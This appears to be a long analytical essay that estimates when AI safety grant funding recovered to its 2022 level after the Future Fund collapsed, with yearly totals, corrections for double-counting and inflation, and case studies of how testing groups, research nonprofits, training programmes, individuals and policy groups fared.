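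The case against counting government and company money as part of the recovery is that most people who lost Future Fund money could not apply for it. An independent researcher who had been expecting $40,000, for example, could not apply to NSF, which accepted only institutions, or to the AI Safety Fund, which chose its first grantees itself. OpenAI accepted individuals, but its smallest standard grant was $100,000, while 45% of the Future Fund's awards had been under $50,000. None of the three programmes would have suited someone running a training course. The new jobs could also hurt nonprofits, which lost experienced staff to government while they were short of money.

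Company money also makes it harder for recipients to be independent. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that governments needed to test models because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The AI Safety Fund tried to avoid this by using an outside administrator, although its advisory committee included experts from AI companies. Since 2025, the companies' industry body has run the fund. The fund can still pay for good research, but an organisation that wants to criticise those companies or campaign for stricter laws would be unwise to depend on it.

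The amounts available to outside researchers were modest. NSF's $20 million, the $9.9 million McAleese counted for OpenAI's programme and the $3 million he counted for the AI Safety Fund in 2024 total about $33 million over two years. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of this and Schmidt apparently about $5 million more, so governments and companies supplied at most $23 million. That is less than the $32 million the Future Fund had committed in about five months. Most of the $23 million was NSF's own $15 million, much of which went to research only loosely connected to severe risks.

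The total for AI safety funding should include the grant programmes, minus the money that other donors supplied. Government institutes and company safety teams should be counted in a separate figure for the field's resources. Combining them with grants would make it look as if a nonprofit could have replaced its Future Fund money sooner than it could.

Berger made a similar distinction in March 2024. He thought the risks of advanced AI were getting much more public attention, but still saw "little other philanthropic funding" for reducing them. This seems slightly too pessimistic given Tallinn's grants in 2023, which were about two-thirds as large as Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants that year. But Berger was right that attention had not yet brought in many large new donors. He concluded that Open Philanthropy should be as eager as ever to fund the area, partly because new laws,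 summits and government institutes had made progress on policy more likely.

Berger also argued that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, which began in 2015, had helped governments respond. Without them, he believed, policymakers would have had fewer experts to advise them and would have acted more slowly. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the British taskforce's hiring supports it. The taskforce recruited from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which had already received Open Philanthropy money. Private grants had therefore trained some of the people ministers could hire when ChatGPT made them want a safety team.

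Larger public grants for outside researchers came after 2024. The British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Amazon. It later raised the total to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants.

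## When total funding passed its 2022 level

AI safety grants from all funders fell by about a quarter in 2023, from roughly $119 million to $90 million. They probably passed their 2022 level slightly in 2024, and in 2025 they were about three times that level. Nearly all the uncertainty is about 2024, for which estimates range from $111 million to $750 million.

### Totals for 2021 to 2025

AI safety funding totaled $90.8 million in 2021 and $118.7 million in 2022. These figures come from a reader who listed the numbers behind the trend line in McAleese's bar chart of yearly totals, which the reader thought was weighted wrongly. The list stops partway through 2023, so the later totals here come from adding up individual funders.

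| Year | Open Philanthropy | Future Fund | Other funders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not separated | – | Not separated | $90.8M |
| 2022 | $73M | $32M | $13.7M | $118.7M |
| 2023 | $46M | – | $44.3M | $90.3M |
| 2024 | $63.6M | – | $47.6M | $111.2M |
| 2025 | $324.3M | – | $36.7M | $361M |

The 2022 figure for other funders is the total minus funding from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and it looks about right. SFF gave AI safety $7 million to $11 million that year. The LTFF recommended $13.0 million over 16 months, or $9.75 million a year. If two-thirds of that went to AI, the share McAleese assumed for 2023, the LTFF gave $6.5 million. Together the two funds gave $13.5 million to $17.5 million, so the 2022 total is either correct or up to $4 million too low.

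The other funders in 2023 were SFF ($30 million), the LTFF ($4.3 million) and NSF ($10 million). McAleese's chart leaves out government grants, but the itemised total for 2024 includes NSF, so the 2023 total should include it too. NSF's programme did not exist in 2022.

The 2025 row uses a somewhat different definition. The Open Philanthropy figure comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which found 189 published grants worth $324.3 million in the organisation's AI fund. For SFF, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 recipients by looking at their websites and put AI's share at 86%, or $29.5 million of the $34.3 million recommended. Manifund contributed $6 million and the LTFF $1.2 million. Some of the Open Philanthropy grants might not meet McAleese's definition, but if only a third of that money did, the total for the four funders would still be $145 million.

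The total for 2021 is a poor baseline because a few cryptocurrency donations inflated it. One anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million that year. McAleese left out the $665 million cryptocurrency donation that FLI received in 2021. Including it would make the 2021 total much higher than that of any of the next four years, even though FLI has passed on only a small part of the money.

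### Money that passes through two funders

Adding up funders' lists counts some dollars twice, such as those Open Philanthropy gives the LTFF to pass on to researchers. McAleese avoided this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF ($3.1 million in 2023) from Open Philanthropy's total.

Leaving those grants in and counting only the LTFF's money from other sources would work equally well. One reader who projected the total for 2024 did this and put the LTFF at just $2 million. The choice affects which funder the money is counted under and occasionally which year, since the LTFF might receive money in December and grant it in February.

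Tallinn also funds other grantmakers, so some of his money can be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1.4 million for the LTFF in the second half of 2021 and $692,000 in the second half of 2023. Its 2024 recommendations include $1.2 million for Longview, $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $90,000 for Manifund. Of these three, McAleese's total for 2024 lists only Manifund separately, so only $90,000 is counted twice. Adding Longview's grants to the total would increase the overlap.

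Open Philanthropy's $5 million contribution to the NSF programme causes a larger overlap, about $2.5 million in each of 2023 and 2024. Total funding in 2024 was so close to its 2022 level that a few million dollars is nearly enough to determine whether it recovered.

### Grants that last several years

McAleese counts a grant in the year the funder made it, however long it lasts. The $11 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 was meant to last five years. Spreading it evenly would give $2.2 million a year from 2021 to 2025.

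| Treatment of the $11M grant | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in 2021 | $90.8M | $118.7M | $90.3M | $111.2M |
| Spread over five years | $82.0M | $120.9M | $92.5M | $113.4M |

Spreading this grant over several years lowers the 2021 total but doesn't change the gap between 2022 and 2024, because it adds the same amount to both years. Multi-year grants made in 2022 matter more. The 2022 total exceeds McAleese's 2024 total by $7.5 million, so the two years would be equal if that much of the 2022 money had paid for work after 2024 and none of the 2024 money was for later years.

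Few lists give the length of every grant, but a simple assumption shows how much it could matter. Suppose that every grant lasts two years and that grantees spend half in each:

money available in a year = ½ × that year's grants + ½ × the previous year's grants.

This gives $105 million in 2022, $105 million in 2023 and $101 million in 2024, so funding no longer falls sharply in 2023 and instead dips slightly in 2024. However, the 2023 figure includes $16 million for the second year of Future Fund grants. If grantees lost all of that in the bankruptcy, they had only $89 million in 2023, and funding did fall that year. Some grantees kept their money, so the actual 2023 figure is somewhere between $89 million and $105 million.

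Counting a grant's full value in a single year is still the practical choice for dating the recovery, but it will distort the 2026 totals much more than earlier ones. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress. Together the two grants total more than $138 million, which exceeds what the entire field received in 2022, but they average only about $58 million a year when spread over their terms.

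### What inflation does to the 2022 level

Consumer prices in the United States rose about 7% between 2022 and 2024 and about 10% between 2022 and 2025. Matching the $118.7 million of 2022 in real terms would therefore have taken about $127 million in 2024 and $131 million in 2025.

Adjusting for inflation makes sense from a grantee's perspective, because grantees care about what the money buys. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data* doubted the adjustment, because funders would otherwise have invested the money and earned more than inflation. That is a reasonable point about what a grant costs the funder, but the commenter accepted the grantee's perspective when others raised it.

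Another commenter suggested adjusting for knowledge workers' wages instead of consumer prices. This would suit AI safety better, since most of the money pays for researchers' time and nonprofits compete with AI companies for staff. If researchers' pay rose faster than consumer prices, funding had to grow more to support as many people as in 2022. Adjusting for consumer prices therefore probably dates the recovery too early.

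### McAleese's total for 2024

McAleese's itemised total for 2024 is $111.2 million, 6% below the 2022 level before inflation and about 13% below it afterwards.

| Source | Amount | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6M | Grants published after January 2025 |
| SFF | $13.2M | Covers only the general round |
| NSF | $10M | A budget, of which Open Philanthropy paid about $2.5M |
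| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $9.9M | Eric Schmidt apparently paid about half |
| FLI | $5M | An estimate from announced programmes |
| LTFF | $4M | About three-quarters of its $5.4M in grants |
| AI Safety Fund | $3M | Tallinn and other donors paid part |
| Manifund | $1.5M | Includes $90,000 from SFF |
| Other | $1M | A rough allowance |
| Total | $111.2M | |

The largest clear omission is part of SFF's funding. Including grants from its round for AI chip safeguards and its Initiative Committee, SFF gave AI safety between $28 million and $32 million in 2024. Using that range instead of $13.2 million raises the total to between $126 million and $130 million.

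Some of this is double-counted. Subtracting $2.5 million for NSF, $90,000 for Manifund and the $1 million that FLI paid towards the chip round leaves $122 million to $126 million. Tallinn's unpublished contribution to the AI Safety Fund could lower the total a little further. By this corrected count, 2024 funding was $4 million to $8 million above the 2022 level before adjusting for inflation, and slightly below it after.

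The margin is small, but the late publication of some grants makes a recovery in 2024 more likely. McAleese counted Open Philanthropy's grants in January 2025, when some from the previous year were probably still missing. Up to $22 million of its technical research grants could have been missing. Only $5 million in late grants would raise even the lower figure to the inflation-adjusted level of $127 million.

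Recovery in 2024 also depended on governments and companies, whose programmes supplied about $15 million of the total after subtracting Open Philanthropy's and Schmidt's contributions. Without that money, the corrected count is between $107 million and $111 million, below the 2022 level even in cash terms. Private donors alone therefore regained their 2022 level in 2024 only if Open Philanthropy published a substantial number of grants late.

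A reader's projection from earlier in 2024 agrees fairly well after two adjustments. It came to $189 million, including $20 million for the British taskforce and $30 million for safety teams inside AI companies. Removing these two items, which pay for staff rather than grants, leaves $139 million. The projection also assumed that FLI would give $30 million, which the reader already doubted. Replacing this with McAleese's $5 million brings the total to $114 million.

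### Replacing Open Philanthropy's share

The choice of figure for Open Philanthropy makes a much bigger difference. Its published AI grants supply 57% of McAleese's total, and its own figure of $168 million for technical work, security and fieldbuilding is more than two and a half times as large. Substituting it gives

$111.2M − $63.6M + $168M = $215.6M.

Adding SFF's missing grants to this $216 million and removing the same overlaps as before gives about $227 million to $231 million. Open Philanthropy's fieldbuilding money probably includes its support for the LTFF, which McAleese had removed. Open Philanthropy usually supplies a little under half of the LTFF's money, so subtracting that support takes off perhaps another $2 million, leaving about $225 million to $229 million.

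The $168 million figure has two other problems that are harder to correct. It includes some fieldbuilding outside AI safety, which makes it too high, but it also appears to leave out AI governance and policy, which would make it too low.

The 2022 total of $118.7 million is not directly comparable with the $225 million for 2024, because the 2022 total includes only Open Philanthropy's published AI grants. The broader figures that Coefficient Giving released in 2026 begin with 2024.

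Without a broader figure for 2022, the comparison depends on how much Open Philanthropy gave that year. Total funding was higher in 2024 unless Open Philanthropy gave more than about $166 million to $170 million in 2022. Other funders gave $45.7 million in 2022, including $32 million from the Future Fund. The Future Fund also paid for fieldbuilding, mostly under its "Effective Altruism" heading. Counting a quarter of that heading raised its AI total for the first few months by 40%, and the same increase on $32 million adds about $13 million. Funders other than Open Philanthropy therefore gave about $59 million on the broader definition. Subtracting this from the 2024 total of $225 million to $229 million leaves $166 million to $170 million.

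Total funding had probably not passed its 2022 level by 2024. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $195 million to longtermist causes in 2022, assuming they received 30% of its giving, and this includes pandemic work. Subtracting $30 million, the amount pandemic work received in 2024, leaves $165 million. Pandemic work may have received more in 2022. In the tally of grants published by August 2022, a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* found that biosecurity made up $14.4 million of Open Philanthropy's $42.5 million in longtermist grants, or 34%. Taking 34% off the $195 million leaves $129 million.

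Open Philanthropy's figure for 2022 was therefore probably between $129 million and $165 million. The top of that range is just under the level at which 2024 funding would fall short of 2022. The range also includes AI policy, which the $168 million for 2024 omits, so the comparison is slightly biased against 2024. Adjusting for inflation lowers the level to about $151 million to $155 million. Most of the range is still below that, but its upper end is not.

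This comparison depends on the 30% share for longtermist causes, which may be wrong for 2022. If the share was 40%, those causes received $260 million that year, and funding on the broad definition was almost certainly lower in 2024 than in 2022.

### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a far higher total for 2024. Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, which the organisation estimated was around 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million, at least four times McAleese's total.

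Rounding explains part of the gap. If the true multiple was 30, the bottom of the range would be $300 million. But the broad count of $225 million to $229 million would require a multiple of between 39 and 67, which is too high to round to 20. The broad count also includes government and company grants, which are not philanthropy, so the mismatch is slightly larger than these figures suggest.

Private donors missing from the broad count could add a fair amount. Longview moved about $30 million in 2024, mostly for AI and other catastrophic risks, and the Navigation Fund may have given AI up to $15 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund probably gave less than its fundraising suggested. *AI safety funder bulletin* cites estimates of $47 million for all the fund's grants so far, including $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, which leaves $7 million for 2023 and 2024 together. Adding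 all of this to the broad count and subtracting about $15 million of government and company money gives at most $266 million for philanthropy.

Reaching even $450 million would take another $184 million. Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants must account for some of that, but probably not all. After funding technical work, security, fieldbuilding, biosecurity and GiveWell's charities, Open Philanthropy had roughly $385 million left in 2024 for everything else, including animal welfare and scientific research. AI policy would have had to take nearly half of that to cover the full $184 million.

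The rest may have come from donors who publish nothing. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It usually helped them make their own grants instead of pooling the money in a fund, so an outsider could easily miss those grants. Some donors may have supported projects that Good Ventures had passed over. Coefficient Giving said that certain conservative AI policy groups, for example, might not suit Good Ventures. It offered this service to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Twenty donors giving the minimum would contribute only $5 million a year, but a few very rich ones could give many times as much.

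The climate comparison deserves some weight because Open Philanthropy knew about grants that outsiders could not see. It also had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI safety funding, since a smaller total would have strengthened its argument that the field needed more donors. But it gave only a rounded multiple and did not list what it had included, so the estimate is better evidence that McAleese's total is too low than of the correct total.

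A newer database shows how much money could be missing. *Announcing Trace* describes the database, which lists more than 4,500 grants and also contains rough estimates where funders report nothing. In August 2026 it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. McAleese's totals for 2014 to 2024, with NSF's money added for 2023, come to only about $550 million. Much of the difference must be growth in 2025 and 2026, and the donation to FLI could account for much of the rest if the database includes it. The announcement gives no yearly totals, so it doesn't show how much funders gave in 2024.

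Neither the database nor the climate comparison shows when funding recovered. Even if philanthropists gave $450 million in 2024, they may also have given far more in 2022 than McAleese found. A larger total for 2024 is evidence of growth only if the search for 2022 funding was equally thorough.

### The historical grant data

The same problem affected an update, from November 2025, of the tally in *Historical EA funding data*. The update converted every year's grants into 2025 dollars and initially led its author to conclude that giving within effective altruism had declined steadily since 2022. A reader compared 2024 with 2022 in the updated data and found these changes:

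| Category | Change from 2022 to 2024, after inflation |
|---|---|
| Global health | −9% |
| Longtermist causes | −13% |
| Effective altruism's own infrastructure | −21% |
| Animal welfare | −23% |
| Other | +23% |

The 13% fall in longtermist funding almost exactly matches the inflation-adjusted fall in AI safety funding in McAleese's uncorrected totals. Both counts draw heavily on Open Philanthropy's published grants and would miss many of the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

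AI safety probably did better than longtermist causes as a whole. By June 2022, the Future Fund had given $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI, so its closure removed more money from biosecurity than from AI. A further breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants suggested that AI accounted for the recent growth, while spending on other longtermist work stayed close to its average over the previous five years.

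After readers supplied more data, the author revised the analysis, and overall giving no longer appeared to be falling. The revised version added money moved by Founders Pledge and Longview. It also replaced Open Philanthropy's totals for 2024 and 2025 with higher ones that allowed for grants that had not yet been published or never would be. One reader had calculated that the public database might be missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

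This makes a continued decline doubtful, but it does not show that giving had grown since 2022. The author warned that the revised figures for 2024 and 2025 were much less comparable with earlier years. Adding newly found money to the recent years but not to 2022 would produce an apparent increase even if giving had stayed the same. For example, Founders Pledge was already moving $25 million in 2022.

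The original tally and the update also differ in how they avoid double-counting money that Open Philanthropy gives through GiveWell. The original removed it from GiveWell's total, while the update removed it from Open Philanthropy's. According to the update's author, the original method seemed to drop any GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, which removes too much when a grant has several donors. This mostly affects global health, but the two versions still should not be joined into one series.

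### Funding in 2025

The increase in 2025 was large enough to remain clear despite nearly all of these problems. Adding the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical work, security and fieldbuilding to the other funders' figures from *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a broad total of about $508 million.

| Funder | Given in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M |
| Longview | $60M |
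| SFF | $35M |
| Macroscopic | $30M |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M |
| LTFF | $1.2M |
| Total | $508M |

Schmidt Sciences is a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Some money appears twice in this table, including $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund, and the bulletin describes many of its figures as best guesses. But Coefficient Giving's $351 million alone is more than the highest plausible estimate of total 2022 funding under the broad definition. If only half of that money was for AI safety, it would still be nearly 50% more than the 2022 total under the narrow definition.

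Government programmes and company grants would add to the $508 million. None of them is necessary to show that funding had recovered by then.

It is much harder to tell whether funding had caught up with what people expected before the collapse. In early 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to triple its total giving to about $1.2 billion by 2025, which is 1.85 times what it gave in 2022. If its AI safety grants had grown by that factor, they would have reached $135 million. The Future Fund would have added $225 million if it had given AI 15% of the $1.5 billion a year that MacAskill calculated. If everyone else had stayed at about $14 million, the total would have been $374 million. The narrow count for 2025 falls just short of this, and the broad count, which covers more kinds of work, exceeds it.

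By this rough measure, funding had about caught up by 2025, mainly because Open Philanthropy put much more of its money into AI than it had in 2022. A different assumption about Bankman-Fried's fortune would give a very different answer.

### The dates of recovery

The narrow count uses published AI safety grants and the announced grant programmes, with the corrections for SFF and overlaps. The broad count replaces Open Philanthropy's published grants with the organisation's own figures for technical work, security and fieldbuilding. Neither count includes the cost of government institutes or company safety teams.

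On the narrow count, the actual 2022 level was $119 million. The Future Fund might have given $13 million to $38 million more, so the projected level was $132 million to $157 million. On the broad count, the actual level was roughly $188 million to $224 million. Adding the Future Fund's missing money, increased by 40% to allow for fieldbuilding, gives a projected level of about $206 million to $277 million.

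| 2022 level | Narrow count | How sure | Broad count | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, in cash | 2024 | Fairly sure: $122M–$126M, and late grants would add to it | 2024 | Fairly sure, but the 2022 figure is an estimate |
| Actual, after inflation | 2024 or 2025 | About even: 2024 needed $127M | 2024 | More likely than not |
| Projected, in cash | 2025 | Fairly sure: only many late grants could make it 2024 | 2024 or 2025 | Unsure: $225M–$229M falls inside the projected range |
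| Projected, after inflation | 2025 | Very sure | 2025 | Fairly sure: 2024 passes only the bottom of the range |

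## Which kinds of organisations recovered and which did not

Established groups that test AI models, study AI progress or train researchers mostly received more money in 2024 than in 2022, while individuals and very new projects received less. Some policy groups could no longer get money from Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, even as its total giving grew.

| Kind of recipient | Example | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
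|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | METR | $1.25M | $3.2M | $17M |
| Research nonprofit | Epoch AI | $2.0M | $7.2M | $4.2M |
| Training programme | MATS | $2.9M | $1.5M | $6.4M |
| Policy and research | Center for AI Safety | $5.2M | Unknown | $5.0M |
| Individuals and new projects | All LTFF grants | About $9M | About $7M | $5.4M |

These are the larger known grants, and most of the groups probably had other income. The LTFF's figures for 2022 and 2023 are estimates based on its monthly averages.

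### Groups that test AI models

METR, which tests whether AI systems can carry out dangerous tasks on their own, grew fastest. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, and the $1.25 million for 2022 is Open Philanthropy's grant to the whole centre. SFF recommended $3.2 million for the team in 2023. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $38 million then came through the Audacious Project for joint work with RAND, an American policy institute. METR's share was about $17 million.

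The Audacious Project is a group of large donors based at the conference organiser TED. Its best-known members, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, mostly give to other causes. McAleese's list of funders for 2024 leaves the project out. Adding the full $38 million would raise the corrected 2024 total from $122–126 million to $160–164 million, above even the projected 2022 level. But METR did not say how many years the money was meant to last, and two organisations could hardly have spent it all in 2024.

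Apollo Research, which tests models and studies their internal workings, also received steady support. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2.18 million, after a first grant in June 2023.

Testing was easier to fund than most AI safety work because funders agreed that it was useful. The survey *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cited testing as an example of funders becoming clearer about what to support by late 2023. Governments and AI companies also wanted the results, and Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on benchmarks.

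### Research nonprofits

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and publishes a dated list of its larger donations, so its income is unusually easy to follow. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists one grant of $1.96 million in 2022, three totalling $7.2 million in 2023, and two totalling $4.2 million in 2024. The fall in 2024 may only reflect when the grants were made. The grants averaged $5.7 million a year over 2023 and 2024, nearly three times the 2022 total.

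Open Philanthropy supplied 98% of the listed money in 2023 and 2024, and 86% of the roughly $10 million in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI listed $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving. That is a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving recommended, so the list probably shows only the first year's payment.

### Training programmes

MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, received more for its third and fourth cohorts than for its second. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's record, lists $1.01 million for the second cohort. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.54 million for the third later in 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists $1.24 million for the fourth.

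Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a grant of $3.38 million in June 2024 for the sixth and seventh cohorts. Adding the $2.38 million from May brings the total to $5.76 million, or $2.9 million per cohort, almost twice what the third cohort received. The table shows a dip in 2023 partly because it includes no grant for the fifth cohort.

Open Philanthropy also changed how it labelled its grants to MATS. It recorded the second and third cohorts under risks from advanced AI, but the fourth, sixth and seventh under building the community that works on catastrophic risks. Counting only grants with the AI label would show MATS losing nearly all its money after 2022, although its support was growing.

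This growth put more pressure on funders that supported individuals. Habryka wrote in August 2023 that many MATS participants were applying to the LTFF for money to continue the research they had started in the programme. He thought their applications were better than usual and could not wait long. Open Philanthropy was paying to train more people just as the LTFF was running out of money to support them afterwards.

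### University groups

Universities had more places to apply for funding than in 2022, but much of the new money was for particular subjects. NSF's awards went mostly to work on making machine learning reliable. Open Philanthropy's benchmark programme paid for tests of AI agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) reports that Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for one on using websites.

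Defun objected that at least two of these grants went to professors who were building agents themselves, so the money could make AI systems more capable. This concern is fair because a good benchmark helps developers as well as safety researchers. But Coefficient Giving reports that Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark it supported at Stanford, has become an important part of pre-release testing of advanced models.

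It is less clear that university research on alignment itself recovered. Before the collapse, the Future Fund had given Cornell $1.5 million for alignment theory, and the LTFF had given $200,000 to a new alignment group at Cambridge. Neither NSF's programme nor the benchmark programme suited this kind of work well. OpenAI's Superalignment grants did, but OpenAI ran only one round. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was in a better position than groups that depended on these later programmes, because its five-year grant from 2021 was still running.

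### Individuals and new projects

The LTFF's reports give the best record of what happened to people seeking small grants. Bergal and colleagues covered January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covered the next 11 months.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
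| Grants paid per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, excluding immediate rejections | 50% | 24% |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37% | 19% |

The LTFF's monthly payments fell by 36% because it made fewer grants. Successful applicants received about as much as before. In the second period, grants ranged from $500 for a laptop to $200,000 for a year of research by John Wentworth, who studies the theory of alignment. Palisade Research, a new organisation that demonstrates dangerous uses of AI, received $98,000 to get started.

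The LTFF first raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because there was less money for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed the new standard. If the 50% acceptance rate had dropped by the same proportion, it would have fallen to 36%. The rate fell further because the LTFF raised its standard several more times in 2023, this time because it was short of money itself.

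By 3 July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending at its rate that spring. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. Some applicants did not know about the hold. In the comments on the fund's report, one person who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and a fund manager apologised.

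Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, set out the shortfall in August. The LTFF wanted to give $1 million a month for six months and needed $200,000 for running costs. It expected $700,000 in donations, and Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 donated, so each dollar was worth three. The gap was therefore

6 × $1M + $0.2M − 3 × $0.7M = $4.1M.

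Open Philanthropy would contribute at most $3.5 million. The expected donations would use up $1.4 million of that, leaving $2.1 million to match another $1.05 million in donations. Donors therefore had to give about $2 million more to close the gap.

By 13 September the LTFF's appeal had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. EA Funds reported on 21 December that donors had used up the whole match, which required $1.75 million in donations. This brought the total to at least $5.25 million, about 85% of the $6.2 million the fund had wanted. Zhang and colleagues say that the fund's standard for grants peaked around September and had returned to its early 2023 level by the time of their report.

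The FTX collapse was only one cause of the shortfall. Linch and calebp also blamed falling technology share and cryptocurrency prices, which had made donors poorer. Open Philanthropy had replaced its regular grants to the LTFF with the temporary match, because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. The change made the LTFF's income less predictable at a bad time, although Open Philanthropy still supplied up to two-thirds of the money raised in the appeal.

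### Less money or more applicants

The LTFF's overall acceptance rate fell from 37% to 19%, mostly because it had less money and partly because more people applied. The number of grants it paid each month dropped by 37%, which would have lowered the acceptance rate to about 23% if the number of applications had stayed the same.

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had grown most before the collapse. The fund received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. It reported 825 over the next 11 months, or 75 a month, which is almost the same as the average for the previous 16 months. However, the acceptance rate for the earlier period seems to be based on fewer applications than the fund received. Some applicants may have withdrawn, and others may not have received a decision until the second period.

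Weaker applications are not a convincing explanation either. The LTFF immediately rejected about 25% of applications in the first period and 19% in the second. Unless its criteria for immediate rejection changed, the share of plainly unsuitable applications fell. Lawrence Chan, one of its fund managers, reviewed a batch of AI safety applications in 2023 and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller share.

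Demand was also high at other funders. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* found that about 600 people and groups had applied to Lightspeed Grants for around $150 million. Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.6 million in grants, about 6% of that amount. The Nonlinear Network, another new source of funding, received about 500 applications. According to the survey, these figures don't show how many of the projects deserved support. Many people probably also applied to several funders.

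The survey attributed the high demand to years of growth in the field. It cited rough estimates of 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022, which implies growth of about 60% a year. ChatGPT then made the subject better known. If the field kept growing at close to that rate, a return to 2022 funding levels would have left much less money per researcher.

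The informal survey relied mostly on anecdotes and published posts, and reported low to medium confidence that AI safety was shorter of money in 2023 than before. It is still useful because it covers the field at about its lowest point. Four of the five grantmakers that had opened that year planned to give a combined total of only $8.5 million to $9.7 million across all their causes, some of it from existing donors such as Tallinn. The fifth, the Nonlinear Network, gave no figure.

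Lightspeed briefly made up for the LTFF's cuts. If the LTFF had kept paying $760,000 a month, it would have given about $3 million more between May 2023 and March 2024. Lightspeed's single round was three times that, and many of its grants went to individuals. But it did not run again in 2024. Habryka later wrote that he had largely stopped working on it because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. If so, Open Philanthropy's decision about Lightcone also removed a possible source of money for many individuals.

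The LTFF never regained its earlier size. It gave about $450,000 a month in 2024 and $1.2 million in all of 2025. A reader of its announcement of a new grant round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) reported that, in early 2025, the fund stated on its application page that it could not make grants ending after 31 August. Someone who applied in February could therefore expect at most about six months of support.

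The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in 2026. It closed because its managers wanted to do other work and because grants to individuals and companies had caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. Other funders had also started making large numbers of small grants by then.

Some people who had depended on small grants no longer needed them. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired several independent researchers whom the LTFF had funded to study the inner workings of language models. The fund then became stricter about such projects, partly because more money and jobs for this work were now available elsewhere. The decline in its grants therefore overstates how much individuals lost, though people working on less popular subjects had fewer alternatives.

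### Why some policy groups stayed short of money

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding several kinds of work. According to Open Philanthropy, these made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and it still planned to give more overall. Good Ventures said it wanted to focus on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. It also stopped expanding into new causes. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees and warned that relying heavily on one donor was risky, especially for work on catastrophic risks.

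The cuts were small for Good Ventures but not for the groups that lost funding. If Good Ventures gave $600 million a year, a 5% cut would be $30 million across all causes. A few months' growth in its other grants could make up that amount in the field's total without helping the groups that lost funding.

Good Ventures did not publish a full list. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, sorted the excluded work into his own categories:

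- Many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- Questions that would remain even if AI were safe, such as whether AI systems might be conscious
- The rationality community, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Programmes for school students, such as Non-Trivial

Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, thought Good Ventures was also giving too little to some other groups. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem influenced by an American donor, and political campaigns could not take money from foundations.

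Todd guessed that many groups in these categories had access to only about 25% of philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that in the SFF round they had faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one other applicants faced. Under Open Philanthropy's logarithmic rule, they would then have had between a third and two-thirds of the money needed to face the same standard as everyone else.

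The Center for AI Safety survived without funding from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.16 million in November 2022, but by the end of 2024 the centre was no longer receiving its money. In 2024, SFF's general round gave the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million. The $2.3 million from SFF's Initiative Committee brought their total to $5 million. Tallinn had thus nearly matched the 2022 grant, but few other groups had a donor willing to give that much.

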